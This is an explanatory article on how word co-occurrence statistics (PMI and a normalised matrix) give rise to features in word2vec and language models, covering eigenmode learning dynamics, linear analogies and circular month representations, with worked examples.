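# Do neural networks form concepts from co-occurrence statistics?

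## What are features, concepts and co-occurrence statistics?

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters, whose values are learned from examples. When the examples are text and the task is to predict some words from others, numbers inside the trained network vary with properties nobody labelled in the text, such as whether a word names a month, is singular or plural, or stands for an animal or a food. Boleda (2026), in *Distributional Semantics*, plots 569 nouns by their learned representations. People, animals and foods fall in different regions, and among the foods "mayonnaise", "ketchup" and "mustard" lie closer to one another than to "jam" or "syrup".

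Researchers who study networks' internals call such patterns features, and often concepts, using the two words interchangeably. But someone who has the concept of mustard can think about mustard, and it isn't obvious that a network can do that just because its numbers differ for mustard and jam. The answer depends on what the numbers are, where they come from and what having a concept requires.

### Neurons, activations and directions

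A neuron in a network takes a list of numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the output of earlier ones as its input. The list of numbers that a layer produces for a given input is its activation vector, or activation for short. A layer with a thousand neurons assigns every input a point in a thousand-dimensional activation space. In a transformer, the design behind current language models, each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer.

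A direction in activation space assigns a fixed weight to each neuron. To find how far an activation lies along a direction, we multiply each neuron's value by its weight and add the results. With two neurons and the direction (0.6, 0.8), the activation (3, 1) scores 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6, while (−1, 2) scores 1. If words for women regularly scored high on some direction and words for men scored low, that direction would track gender, even if no single neuron did. The best-known evidence for such directions is the contested result that the vector for "king", minus "man", plus "woman", lands near "queen". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) list this result among the observations that led them to think of features as directions.

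The weights start out random. To train a language model, engineers feed it text, and at each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm called gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. Older and simpler systems such as word2vec learn to predict which words occur near each other, and they produce one fixed vector per word, called a static embedding. "Mouse" therefore has the same vector whether it means the animal or the computer device. In a language model, the activation for "mouse" changes with the sentence, though the lowest layer still holds a table of token embeddings that Boleda likens to the older word vectors. Neither procedure supplies labels such as "month" or "animal", so the network must learn any such category from the arrangement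 of words.

### Co-occurrence and pointwise mutual information

Co-occurrence statistics are counts of how often pairs of words or items appear within the same window, sentence, document or image. Raw counts mislead, because common words turn up next to everything. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this by comparing the observed rate with the rate that chance would give:

PMI(i, j) = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ]

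Here P(i) and P(j) are the probabilities of the two items, and P(i, j) is the probability that they occur together. A PMI of zero means the pair occurs as often as it would if the items were independent.

Church and Hanks (1990), in *Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography*, counted word pairs in 15 million words of Associated Press text. "Doctors" occurred 1,105 times and "nurses" 241 times. If the words were in random order, "nurses" would be expected to appear at any given distance after "doctors" about 0.018 times (1,105 × 241 / 15,000,000). It actually appeared within a five-word window after "doctors" 30 times, about 1,700 times the expected count. The pair's score is the base-2 logarithm of that ratio, 10.7. However, the window has four positions for the second word, so the expected count should be four times higher. Correcting for this lowers the score by 2 to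 8.7, which still means the pair occurred over 400 times as often as expected by chance. The pair "a" and "doctors" occurred more often, 41 times, but "a" is so common that about 84 occurrences would be expected by chance. Its score of 0.95 falls below zero after the same correction.

A co-occurrence statistic depends on the size of the window in which words are counted. Short windows pick out set phrases like "bread and butter", while longer ones pick up relations of meaning. The statistic also depends on whether word order counts. PMI is symmetric, but the measure that Church and Hanks used is not. In a later corpus, they found "doctors" before "nurses" 99 times and the reverse only 10 times. Small counts are unstable, so they ignored pairs seen five times or fewer. It is even harder to show that two words occur together less often than chance predicts. If each word occurs ten times per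 million, chance predicts a joint probability of one in ten billion, and a corpus of tens of millions of words is too small to show that the true figure is lower. A pair that never occurs has a PMI of minus infinity. The normalised co-occurrence matrix, a related measure, avoids this problem because it is bounded.

It may seem odd that counts of neighbours should carry information about categories at all. Li (2017), in *Learning Features from Co-occurrences*, proves that under one condition they carry all of it. Take the category "animal" and the neighbouring word "vet". Suppose that "vet" appears at one rate beside animal words, whichever animal it is, and at a different rate beside all other words. Then

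P(vet | word) = P(vet | not animal) + [P(vet | animal) − P(vet | not animal)] × P(animal | word)

which is a straight line. Anyone who knows how often each word keeps company with "vet" can order the words by how likely they are to name animals, without ever having seen the label. The condition almost never holds exactly, as Li grants; "vet" is surely commoner beside "dog" than beside "shrimp". In the realistic case a good context word is one that depends strongly on the category and weakly on the particular word within it. Using many context words together can only raise the ceiling on performance, although a given classifier may still do worse with the longer list.

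### The distributional hypothesis

The linguistic idea predates its use in computing. In *Distributional Structure*, Harris (1954) defined the distribution of an element as the sum of all its environments, meaning the arrays of other elements it occurs with. Boleda states the distributional hypothesis as the claim that similarity in meaning results in similarity of distribution. For example, "cat" and "dog" both fit the gap in "I just took my __ to the vet" because of what they mean. People who build word vectors make the reverse inference, from similar distribution to similar meaning. This inference is less secure, because "hot" and "cold" fit most of the same sentences even though they are opposites.

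The distributional hypothesis can be read in two ways. On the modest reading, a word's distribution is evidence of its meaning, good enough to recover much of it. On the stronger reading, which draws on Wittgenstein's remark that the meaning of a word is its use in the language, there is no further meaning to recover. The slogan textbooks usually attach to the hypothesis, J. R. Firth's "You shall know a word by the company it keeps" (1957), is compatible with both readings. Brunila and LaViolette argue in *What company do words keep?* that Firth and Harris held theories of meaning that differ in many ways, with one limited to linguistic forms and the other including a wider context.

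Harris's view gives little support to the stronger reading. He held that one can describe a language completely by the relative occurrence of its parts, with no appeal to meaning, and for that reason he did not equate distribution with meaning. He wrote that the structures of form and meaning are similar in various respects but not identical. Sound change and borrowing can leave one word with several unrelated meanings, and a person can have an idea that the available language does not readily express.

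Another objection, about grounding, is that a system that learns only from relations among words has no evident connection to what the words are about. In Boleda's example, someone says "The cat is sleeping" one afternoon, referring to a particular cat, Lola. Statistics about the word "cat" don't identify her. Models that also train on images can simulate reference to some extent, but Boleda regards the issue as unresolved.

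The modest reading is enough to explain features. If distribution carries information about meaning, a network that fits the distribution may come to track meaning. Moving directly from this to the claim that the network has concepts would require something like the stronger reading, which is a contested position in the philosophy of language rather than a finding about networks.

### Features and concepts

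A feature is a property of the input that some part of a network's activations tracks. Researchers usually take that part to be a direction in activation space. Anyone with access to a network's activations can measure whether it has a given feature. A concept is what a thinker uses to think of a kind, a property or an individual. Having a concept of something takes more than tracking it. The mercury in a thermometer tracks temperature very well, but nobody thinks it has the concept of temperature. Philosophical theories of concepts disagree about what else is needed.

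Papers on interpretability, the study of what neural networks learn and how they work, seldom distinguish features from concepts. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) describes one method as extracting "concepts (or 'features')" from activation space. Elhage and colleagues considered three working definitions of a feature. The broadest counts any function of the input, which would admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Another counts only human-understandable "concepts" present in the input, which would exclude anything that a protein-folding model had discovered and people did not yet understand. They leaned towards a third, which defines a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network will reliably dedicate a neuron to representing. They admitted that this is slightly circular, and advised against settling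 on any definition too early.

Researchers blur the difference between a direction and a concept partly because of how they name directions. They look at the inputs that score high on a direction and name it with the closest human word, so "the direction that is active for months" easily becomes "the model's concept of a month". The difference also doesn't matter for many practical purposes. An engineer who wants to stop a model from producing insecure code needs a direction that works, whether or not it counts as a concept.

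Some authors have also redefined the word "concept". *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that can be identified across different contexts, whether or not humans have a name for it. It defines a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that predicts the presence of a concept and causally affects its expression. These definitions are legitimate and convenient, but neither mentions a thinker, so a network can have concepts in this sense without having them in the sense that people do.

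### Feature concentration

"Feature concentration" describes how much a network gathers its information about a property into a few neurons, one direction or a small subspace, rather than spreading it widely. The phrase is not an established technical term. In the most concentrated case, a single neuron represents the property, like the neurons in the image classifier InceptionV1 that respond to curves. The next case is a single direction that draws on many neurons, followed by a small subspace made up of a few directions that work together. A property with a cyclic order, such as the month of the year, needs at least two dimensions if its representation is to form a closed circle. In the least concentrated case, the information is spread over much of the network, and no small set of neurons or directions holds it.

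Where a feature falls on this scale depends partly on the layer. The individual coordinates of a word embedding have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues point out that multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix M, and the weights that follow by M⁻¹, changes the coordinates but leaves the model's behavior exactly the same. So it makes no sense to ask whether one coordinate is the gender feature. The question does make sense for a neuron in a layer where a function like ReLU acts on each neuron separately, but the answer is often no, perhaps because networks store more features than they have dimensions (superposition).

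How concentrated a representation appears also depends on how the experimenter searches for it. Researchers have found a single direction in the residual stream that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request. Barez and colleagues warn that this direction may be only part of how the model represents refusal, which may involve several layers and unidentified structures.

### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

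A probe is a simple model, usually a linear one, that an experimenter trains to predict a property from a network's activations. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the activations carry information about the property. In an intervention, the experimenter changes an activation, for instance by adding or removing a direction, and checks whether the output changes as expected. This tests whether the network uses the information.

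A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Unlike a probe, it doesn't need a list of properties in advance. People or automated systems then name each direction based on the inputs that activate it.

### The claim in three steps

The idea that neural networks form concepts from co-occurrence statistics bundles together three claims:

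1. Training on co-occurrence statistics yields features.
2. Larger networks form such features reliably.
3. Such features are the model's own concepts.

Any one of these claims could be false even if the others are true. Co-occurrence might be only a minor source of features, especially in language models, because next-token prediction depends on word order and long stretches of context, which pair counts summarize only crudely. Or the features might be real in the networks researchers have studied but vary with network size or between training runs. Experiments on winning tickets (sparse subnetworks that can train as well as the full network) bear on this possibility. Or features might form in every network because of co-occurrence and still not be concepts, just as the height of a mercury column tracks temperature without being a concept.

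Definitions can hide these failures. Elhage and colleagues favoured defining a feature as what a large enough network reliably represents, which makes the claim about size true by definition. Barez and colleagues define a concept as any reusable unit of information, which leaves very little to show about concepts. The plainer definitions above, of a feature as a property that activations track and a concept as a thing that a thinker uses, leave all three claims open to evidence.

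Harris faced a similar problem with people instead of networks when he asked whether distributional structure really exists. He answered that it exists in the language as much as any scientific structure exists in the data it describes. Whether it also exists in the speakers is a factual question that analyzing texts does not directly settle. Answering it requires outside evidence, such as association tests or newly coined words. For example, English had "analytic", "periodic" and "periodicity" before logicians began to use "analyticity", which fitted the existing pattern. Harris argued that even this shows only that speakers had the habit of combining those parts when they coined the word, not that they had it beforehand.

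## How does training on co-occurrence counts produce features?

Word2vec is the easiest model in which to check whether training on co-occurrence statistics produces features, because it learns from nothing else. It is also simple enough that we can work out its mathematics almost completely, so we can predict from the counts alone which features it will form and in what order.

### What word2vec learns to predict

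The usual version of word2vec, skip-gram with negative sampling, keeps two vectors for every word, one for when the word is at the centre of a window of text and one for when it is a neighbour. Training uses real pairs of words that occur near each other in the text, such as "cat" and "vet", and random pairs that the algorithm draws independently, such as "cat" and "treaty". A pair's score is the inner product of its two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching coordinates. Each training step adjusts the vectors slightly so that real pairs score higher and random pairs score lower. "Cat" and "dog" end up with similar vectors because both have to score high with "vet", "fur" and "leash".

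How high a score should go depends on the counts. Suppose that the algorithm draws k random pairs for every real one, and let x be the score of words i and j. Their share of the loss, the quantity that training reduces, is

P(i, j) log(1 + e^(−x)) + k P(i) P(j) log(1 + e^x)

Raising x makes the real pairs cheaper and the random pairs dearer. The two effects balance when

x = log [ P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) ] − log k

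which is the PMI of the two words minus a constant. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, drew the consequence: word2vec implicitly factorises a matrix of PMI values, all shifted by the same constant. To factorise a matrix is to find two smaller tables whose product reproduces it.

With 10,000 words, the PMI matrix has 100 million cells, while a table of 200-dimensional vectors for those words holds 2 million numbers. The vectors can't store every cell separately, so they have to capture patterns that many cells share. If "cat", "dog" and "horse" all co-occur with "vet", "fur" and "leash", one direction in the embedding space can account for the nine cells for those pairs.

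Levy and Goldberg's result doesn't establish which regularities low-dimensional vectors preserve, because the scores can equal the shifted PMI values exactly only if the vectors have enough dimensions, and in practice they never do. Word2vec doesn't find the low-dimensional approximation to the PMI matrix with the smallest squared error. A least-squares fit wastes most of its capacity on pairs of words that almost never occur together, because their PMI is hugely negative. Levy and Goldberg found that word2vec did better on analogies than a direct factorisation, and they conjectured that this was because it weights pairs unequally.

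### From PMI to the normalised matrix

Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025), in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*, took another route. Instead of approximating the solution, they approximated the loss and then solved it exactly. When the vectors are small, all the scores are near zero, and the logarithms in the loss are close to simple quadratic curves. With one random pair for every real pair, and up to a constant and an overall factor, the loss for a pair becomes

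P(i, j) (x²/4 − x) + P(i) P(j) (x²/4 + x)

This is lowest at

x = (P(i, j) − P(i) P(j)) / (½ (P(i, j) + P(i) P(j)))

which is the corresponding entry of M*, the normalised co-occurrence matrix. For a pair that occurs 20 per cent more often than chance, the PMI is 0.1823 and the entry in M* is 0.1818. The two measures part company only for extreme pairs. Entries of M* always lie between −2 and 2, so no pair can dominate the fit.

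Karkada and colleagues made two further simplifications. They used the same vector for a word as centre and as neighbour, and they weighted the pairs so that every cell of the matrix counts equally. The whole loss then reduces to the squared difference between the inner products and M*, added up over all cells. A standard theorem of linear algebra gives the best solution in d dimensions:

W = Φ√Λ

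Each row of W is the embedding of one word. The columns of Φ are the d leading eigenvectors of M*, and Λ holds their eigenvalues.

### Eigenmodes in a language of four words

An eigenvector of M* is a list of numbers, one for each word. Multiplying any such list by M* gives each word a new number, which is the sum of all the old numbers, each weighted by how strongly the two words associate. This changes the proportions between the numbers in most lists, but it multiplies every number in an eigenvector by the same factor, called the eigenvalue. The eigenvalue is large and positive when words with the same sign tend to appear together and words with opposite signs tend not to.

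Take a language with only four words, "cat", "dog", "stock" and "bond", each with probability 1/4. Suppose that a word occurs near another instance of itself 2.0 times as often as chance predicts, near the other word on its topic 1.2 times as often, and near each word on the other topic 0.4 times as often. M* is then

| | cat | dog | stock | bond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.667 | 0.182 | −0.857 | −0.857 |
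| dog | 0.182 | 0.667 | −0.857 | −0.857 |
| stock | −0.857 | −0.857 | 0.667 | 0.182 |
| bond | −0.857 | −0.857 | 0.182 | 0.667 |

Give the animals +1 and the financial words −1. After multiplication "cat" gets 0.667 + 0.182 + 0.857 + 0.857 = 2.56, "dog" gets the same, and the other two get −2.56. The pattern has kept its shape, so it is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 2.56. The matrix has four eigenmodes in all:

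| Eigenmode | cat | dog | stock | bond | Eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic contrast | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | 2.56 |
| Cat against dog | +1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Stock against bond | 0 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0.48 |
| Constant | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −0.87 |

Each pattern is scaled to length one and multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue to give the embeddings. An embedding with one dimension puts "cat" and "dog" at 0.80 and "stock" and "bond" at −0.80. It stores only the topic, so "cat" and "dog" are the same point. With three dimensions, "cat" becomes (0.80, 0.49, 0) and "dog" becomes (0.80, −0.49, 0), while "stock" and "bond" separate along the third coordinate. With two dimensions, the second coordinate may hold the contrast between "cat" and "dog", the contrast between "stock" and "bond", or a mixture, because the two contrasts have equal eigenvalues.

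A fourth dimension would stay empty because the constant mode has a negative eigenvalue, and vectors cannot reproduce a negative mode when each word has only one vector. Leaving this mode out makes every inner product 0.22 too high but preserves the differences between them. This hardly matters on real text. Karkada and colleagues found 4,795 non-negative eigenvalues in a matrix for 10,000 words, far more than their 200-dimensional embeddings could use.

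This calculation used no labels for "animal" or "finance". It produced the topic coordinate because separating the words by topic reproduces more of the table than any other single contrast. The axes of a trained embedding are arbitrary, so researchers recover such features with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most.

### One mode after another

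The same theory gives the course of training. Let y be the variance that the embeddings have along one eigenmode, and λ the mode's eigenvalue. If the embeddings start out very small, then in suitable units of time

dy/dt = y (λ − y)

Growth follows an S-shaped logistic curve. It is slow at first because y is tiny, then speeds up, then levels off as y approaches λ. The mode reaches about half of λ at time (1/λ) ln(λ/y₀), where y₀ is its starting value. In the four-word language with y₀ = 0.001, the topic contrast reaches its halfway point at time 3.1 and the two finer contrasts reach theirs at time 12.8. For a long stretch in between, the model separates animals from finance but treats "cat" and "dog" as the same word. Stopping training during that stretch has nearly the same effect as allowing only one dimension.

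The proof is complete for embeddings that start aligned with the eigenvectors. For small random starting values, Karkada and colleagues derived the same behaviour by dropping terms that become negligible, and left a fully rigorous argument to later work.

### How well the theory matches real text

Karkada and colleagues trained word2vec and their simplified model on 2.0 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and 200 dimensions. They also computed embeddings without training, by factorising three matrices: M*, ordinary PMI, and positive PMI, which replaces negative values with zero. The analogy score below is the share of questions such as "man is to woman as king is to what?" that vector arithmetic answers correctly. The other two scores measure how well a model's ranking of word pairs by similarity agrees with people's ranking.

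| Test | word2vec | Simplified model | M* | Positive PMI | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google analogies | 68.0% | 65.1% | 66.3% | 50.6% | 8.4% |
| MEN similarity | 0.744 | 0.755 | 0.755 | 0.740 | 0.448 |
| WordSim353 similarity | 0.698 | 0.682 | 0.683 | 0.690 | 0.221 |

Factorising M* took about ten minutes on a home graphics card and came within two points of word2vec on analogies. The similarity tests separate the methods less, since positive PMI does about as well on them as any other method. The leading components of word2vec and the simplified model also line up closely, while those of positive PMI diverge after the first few. This agreement in direction matters more than the similar scores, which could agree for the wrong reasons.

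The leading features correspond to common topics on Wikipedia. Words close to the first component include "jones", "scott" and "frank" (biography), those close to the second include "government", "council" and "national" (government), and those close to the third include "adjacent", "located" and "built" (geography). The words nearest the hundredth component are "il", "northern", "di" and "worker", which share no apparent theme. The theory predicts this feature just as it predicts the biography one, so co-occurrence counts can produce features that don't match any category people have a name for.

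The match has limits. In word2vec itself, the modes mix a little during training. When Karkada and colleagues added their two simplifications separately, on a smaller corpus of English, the quadratic loss hardly changed the course of learning, while the equal weighting of pairs produced the clean one-at-a-time steps. The vocabulary covered only 53 per cent of the analogy questions. The researchers didn't test GloVe, the other well-known method for making word vectors, or models with separate vectors for centre words and their neighbours.

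### Why broad categories come first

In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) had found the same S-shaped curves while trying to explain why children generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, a salmon, an oak or a rose, and learns to output its properties, including whether it can move or fly and whether it has bark or petals. The network is linear, meaning it only multiplies by weights and adds. It has two layers of weights, W¹ and W², so its output for an input x is W²W¹x.

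A singular value decomposition splits the table of correlations between items and properties into modes, each of which pairs a pattern over items with a pattern over properties. One mode separates canary and salmon from oak and rose, and links that contrast to moving and having roots. Another separates canary from salmon and links this to flying and swimming. A mode's singular value s measures how much of the table it accounts for. The animal–plant mode covers all four items and has the larger value. Saxe and colleagues solved the equations of training and found that a mode takes about (τ/s) ln(s/ε) to learn, where ε is its small starting strength and τ depends on the learning rate and the number of examples. Ignoring the logarithm, a mode with twice the singular value takes half as long to learn.

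This order comes from having two layers. Each layer's weights change in proportion to the other's, so learning is very slow when both are near zero, and the strongest mode is the first to speed up. A network with one layer of weights can compute the same functions, but each pass through the data removes the same fraction of every mode's remaining error, so no stages appear. Word embeddings behave like the two-layer network because each score is a product of two learned vectors.

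The solution assumes small random starting weights, a low learning rate and inputs that are nearly uncorrelated with one another. Under these assumptions, the network learns strong modes first, so it learns a broad distinction before a narrow one only if the broad one accounts for more of the data. If a corpus rarely mentioned plants, the contrast between birds and fish could well come before the one between animals and plants. As evidence that the account carries over to nonlinear networks, Saxe and colleagues compare their solution with an earlier simulation of a nonlinear network, in which animals separated from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally the individual items. The two plots look very much alike, though this resemblance doesn't test the formula for learning times.

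In their setting, someone has to supply the properties, but word counts can be used instead. Nava and Wyart (2026) proved in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* that if words closer together in a taxonomy co-occur more often, the leading eigenvectors of M* split the taxonomy's broad branches before its finer ones.

### Why king − man + woman lands near queen

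Gender is a harder case than topic because words on many different topics differ in gender. For vector arithmetic to work, the vector from "man" to "woman" has to be nearly the same as the vector from "king" to "queen", although the four words appear near quite different words.

Earlier papers give conditions on the co-occurrence counts under which analogies hold as vector arithmetic, such as king − man + woman ≈ queen. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (2018) gives an exact condition, under some assumptions about the embedding. It scores each pair of words by PMI plus the log of their joint probability. The score must be the same for king–queen as for man–woman, and the same for king–man as for queen–woman, and the four words must also lie in a plane in a suitable sense. *Analogies Explained* (2019) derives the arithmetic from paraphrase, roughly the idea that "king" and "woman"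 taken together appear with the same surrounding words as "queen" and "man", and works out the error terms. Neither paper explains why real text would meet these conditions.

*On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation for these analogies. It models a word as a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or male, each of which independently affects which other words the word appears with. The ratio of observed to chance co-occurrence is then a product with one factor per attribute, so its logarithm, the PMI, is a sum with one term per attribute.

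A small example shows how this produces the arithmetic. Suppose that two words which agree on royalty co-occur 1.6 times as often as chance and two that differ 0.4 times as often, while for gender the factors are 1.2 and 0.8. "King" and "queen" then co-occur at 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28 times the chance rate, and "king" and "woman" at 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 times. The PMI matrix for the four words has one eigenmode for royalty and one for gender, plus a negative constant mode that the embedding drops. The resulting vectors are

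| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| king | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| queen | 0.83 | −0.45 |
| man | −0.83 | 0.45 |
| woman | −0.83 | −0.45 |

King minus man plus woman is (0.83, −0.45), which is "queen" exactly.

The analogy arithmetic depends on the logarithm. If we factorise the raw ratios instead, another mode appears that encodes the product of the two attributes, positive for "king" and "woman" and negative for "queen" and "man". On that mode, king − man + woman falls on the opposite side from "queen". The mode's eigenvalue is 0.48, against 0.80 for gender, but only 0.06 in M*, which stays close to PMI. Korchinski and colleagues found that on Wikipedia, embeddings built from logarithms always scored higher than those built from raw ratios on a standard set of 19,544 analogy questions. In their model, the arithmetic also still works with random noise in the counts and after 85 per cent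 of the words are removed.

Real embeddings are less tidy than the example. Karkada and colleagues examined difference vectors such as man − woman and found that an attribute usually draws on a handful of leading eigenmodes rather than having one to itself, while the many later modes contribute mostly noise. The average difference between two forms of the same verb, for example, relies on modes connected with history and change over time. As the number of dimensions grows, the direction of japan + (paris − france) gets further from that of "tokyo", but it also gets further from those of other words, so "tokyo" remains the closest candidate. The usual score also excludes the three words in the question from the possible answers.

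### Removing the sentences that pair the words

In 2020, Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos removed every sentence that contained both members of a pair, such as "king" and "queen" or "men" and "women", and the analogies persisted, according to Korchinski and colleagues. This suggests that the analogies don't depend on phrases that link the two words directly, such as "the king and queen".

The gender direction survives the removal of sentences that contain both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen", even though the condition in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* depends on how often those two words occur together. The attribute model explains why. "King" has one feminine counterpart but thousands of other neighbours, and its maleness affects how often it occurs with all of them. With eight attributes there are 256 possible words, and only one cell in each row of the co-occurrence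 matrix belongs to a pair that differs only in gender. Deleting those cells changes the matrix by an amount of order 16, while the eigenvalues of the attributes are of order 256. The eigenvectors therefore barely move, and they move less as the vocabulary grows.

Korchinski and colleagues ran a version of the test on Wikipedia. For each family of analogies, they set the matching cells of the PMI matrix to zero. Accuracy dropped only slightly, although noisy modes did more damage when the embeddings had many dimensions. This intervention is milder than deleting sentences, because a PMI of zero means that two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, whereas after deletion they never co-occur. Zeroing the cells also leaves every other count intact. Still, both experiments suggest that two words don't need to appear together for an embedding to place them correctly, because the feature depends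 on how each word co-occurs with the rest of the vocabulary.

The model's weak point is its assumption that attributes are independent. Korchinski and colleagues mention two cases it doesn't cover: words with several senses, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy. "Pregnant" would be another, since it appears with feminine words for people but rarely with "queen" in a text about chess.

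### What changes in a deep nonlinear network

Most of these assumptions fail in a language model. Karkada and colleagues point out that when a model predicts the next token from stretches of L tokens, its target is a table with L dimensions rather than two. Pair counts are still implicit in that larger table, which is a reason to expect a language model to learn the same features, but the theorem about eigenmodes no longer applies. They conjecture that explaining large language models will require a theory of how networks learn sparse tables of this kind. Their current theory also covers only static embeddings, not activations that change with the sentence.

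Nonlinearity causes a separate problem. As *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) explains, deep linear networks can represent only linear functions, however many layers they have, and the analysis separates the coupled equations for the weights into one equation for each mode. This generally fails with ReLU neurons, because whether a neuron is on depends on its total input, so growth in one mode can switch off a neuron that another mode was using. However, ReLU neurons also let the network form features that no linear function of the input captures, such as "exactly one of these two attributes is present".

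Even without ReLU, a network learns modes separately only in a special case. A general theorem in *Neural Quadratic Forms* (2026) shows that modes grow independently along logistic curves when the data do not couple one mode to another and the starting weights are already a combination of those modes. In the middle layers of a deep network, the inputs are activations from earlier layers. These activations are correlated and keep changing as the earlier layers learn.

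The order of learning depends on the loss as well as the data. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) applies the analysis of Saxe and colleagues to a simplified model of next-token training. When the squared error is suitably weighted, this model learns all its modes at the same time instead of one after another. Language models use cross-entropy loss instead, so they don't necessarily follow either pattern.

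Whether features form at all depends most on the assumption that the weights start small. Karkada and colleagues contrast their setting with the neural tangent kernel regime, in which an extremely wide network fits its data while its weights barely move from their random starting values. Such a network can predict well, but its weights don't align with the directions that matter for the task, even when its training counts contain clear structure.

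## Which shapes of concept representation do word statistics predict?

For most words, finding the eigenmodes of M* means counting word pairs in a corpus and diagonalising a very large matrix by computer. The result predicts the embeddings but does little to explain their shape. Months, years and places are easier because we know their order or layout in advance. If co-occurrence follows that layout closely enough, we can derive the modes by hand and compare them with what a network has learned. We can do the same for words in a taxonomy, such as "bird" and "animal".

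Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles, and that the models use these circles for modular addition, such as working out which month comes four months after October. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed that work and traced the circles to word counts.

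### Why months form a circle

If the rate at which two months co-occur, relative to chance, depends only on the interval between them, it is the same for March and May as for October and December, and also for November and January, since the calendar wraps around. The part of M* that covers the months is then a circulant matrix, in which each row is the row above shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Its eigenvectors are sines and cosines that complete a whole number of cycles in a year, whatever numbers the rows contain.

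Four seasons are enough to show this. Let M* be

| | winter | spring | summer | autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| winter | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| spring | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| summer | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| autumn | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

The pattern with winter at +1, summer at −1 and the other two seasons at 0 is a cosine sampled at four points. Multiplying it by the table gives winter 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2, summer −1.2 and the others 0, so its eigenvalue is 1.2. Moving the pattern on by one season gives a sine, with spring at +1 and autumn at −1. It has the same eigenvalue, because shifting every season by one leaves the table unchanged. After scaling, the two patterns put winter at (0.77, 0), spring at (0, 0.77), summer at (−0.77, 0) and autumn at (0, −0.77), which are evenly spaced points on a circle.

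A faster pattern, with +1 for winter and summer and −1 for spring and autumn, has an eigenvalue of only 0.2. As a third coordinate, it raises winter and summer by 0.22 and lowers spring and autumn by the same amount, which bends the circle into a saddle. The remaining pattern is constant and only shifts the whole figure. Karkada and colleagues found the same saddle when they plotted the twelve months in three dimensions.

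Symmetry fixes the form of the modes but not their sizes, which depend on how fast association falls with the interval. On Wikipedia the fall is close to exponential, as exp(−Δx/σ), where Δx is the interval and σ sets the rate. The year has length 2 in these units, so σ = 1 means that association drops by a factor of e over six months. For many evenly spaced words, the mode that completes n cycles a year then has an amplitude proportional to

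a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

For σ = 1, the first three amplitudes are 0.43, 0.22 and 0.15. Variance is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so the once-a-year pair of modes accounts for about 59 per cent of the variance, the twice-a-year pair for 16 per cent and the next pair for 7 per cent. A plot of the first two principal components therefore shows a circle, and the faster modes add only small ripples in further dimensions.

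Slow modes have larger eigenvalues because neighbouring months appear in similar contexts. A slow wave gives neighbours the same sign, so their strong associations add to its eigenvalue, while a fast wave gives many neighbours opposite signs, which cancels much of the sum. This advantage shrinks if association is very local. At σ = 0.2 the amplitudes are 0.54, 0.39 and 0.30, and the ripples would be easy to see.

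Real counts fit the assumption well. Karkada and colleagues counted words in 3.37 million Wikipedia articles (2.72 billion tokens), with a vocabulary of 25,000. The month-by-month part of M* was nearly circulant, and the exponential curve fitted it everywhere except on the diagonal, which pairs each month with itself. That misfit matters little, because adding the same amount to every diagonal cell raises every eigenvalue equally and leaves their order unchanged. When they treated each date, such as "January 1", as a single word, the 365 dates also traced the predicted curves.

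They then gave prompts such as "The month of the year is January" to Gemma 2 2B, an open language model with two billion parameters, and recorded the residual stream at the last token. The months again formed a circle, and the table of inner products between them looked much like the predicted one.

The theory predicts absolute scale less well. It assumes that M* has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative eigenvalues as positive ones. The predicted amplitudes are therefore usually off by a common factor, though their ratios and the frequencies are correct.

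### Years and places

Any corpus has a first and a last year, so the waves need not complete a whole number of cycles. For an exponential fall-off, their frequencies solve an equation that depends on σ. With σ = 1 and time running from −1 to 1, the first two modes are sin(2.03x) and cos(3.29x), apart from scaling and centring. The first mode rises through most of the period. The second is highest in the middle and falls towards both ends, which bends the line of years into a horseshoe. The second mode's amplitude is about two-thirds of the first's, compared with about half for the months, so the curvature is easier to see.

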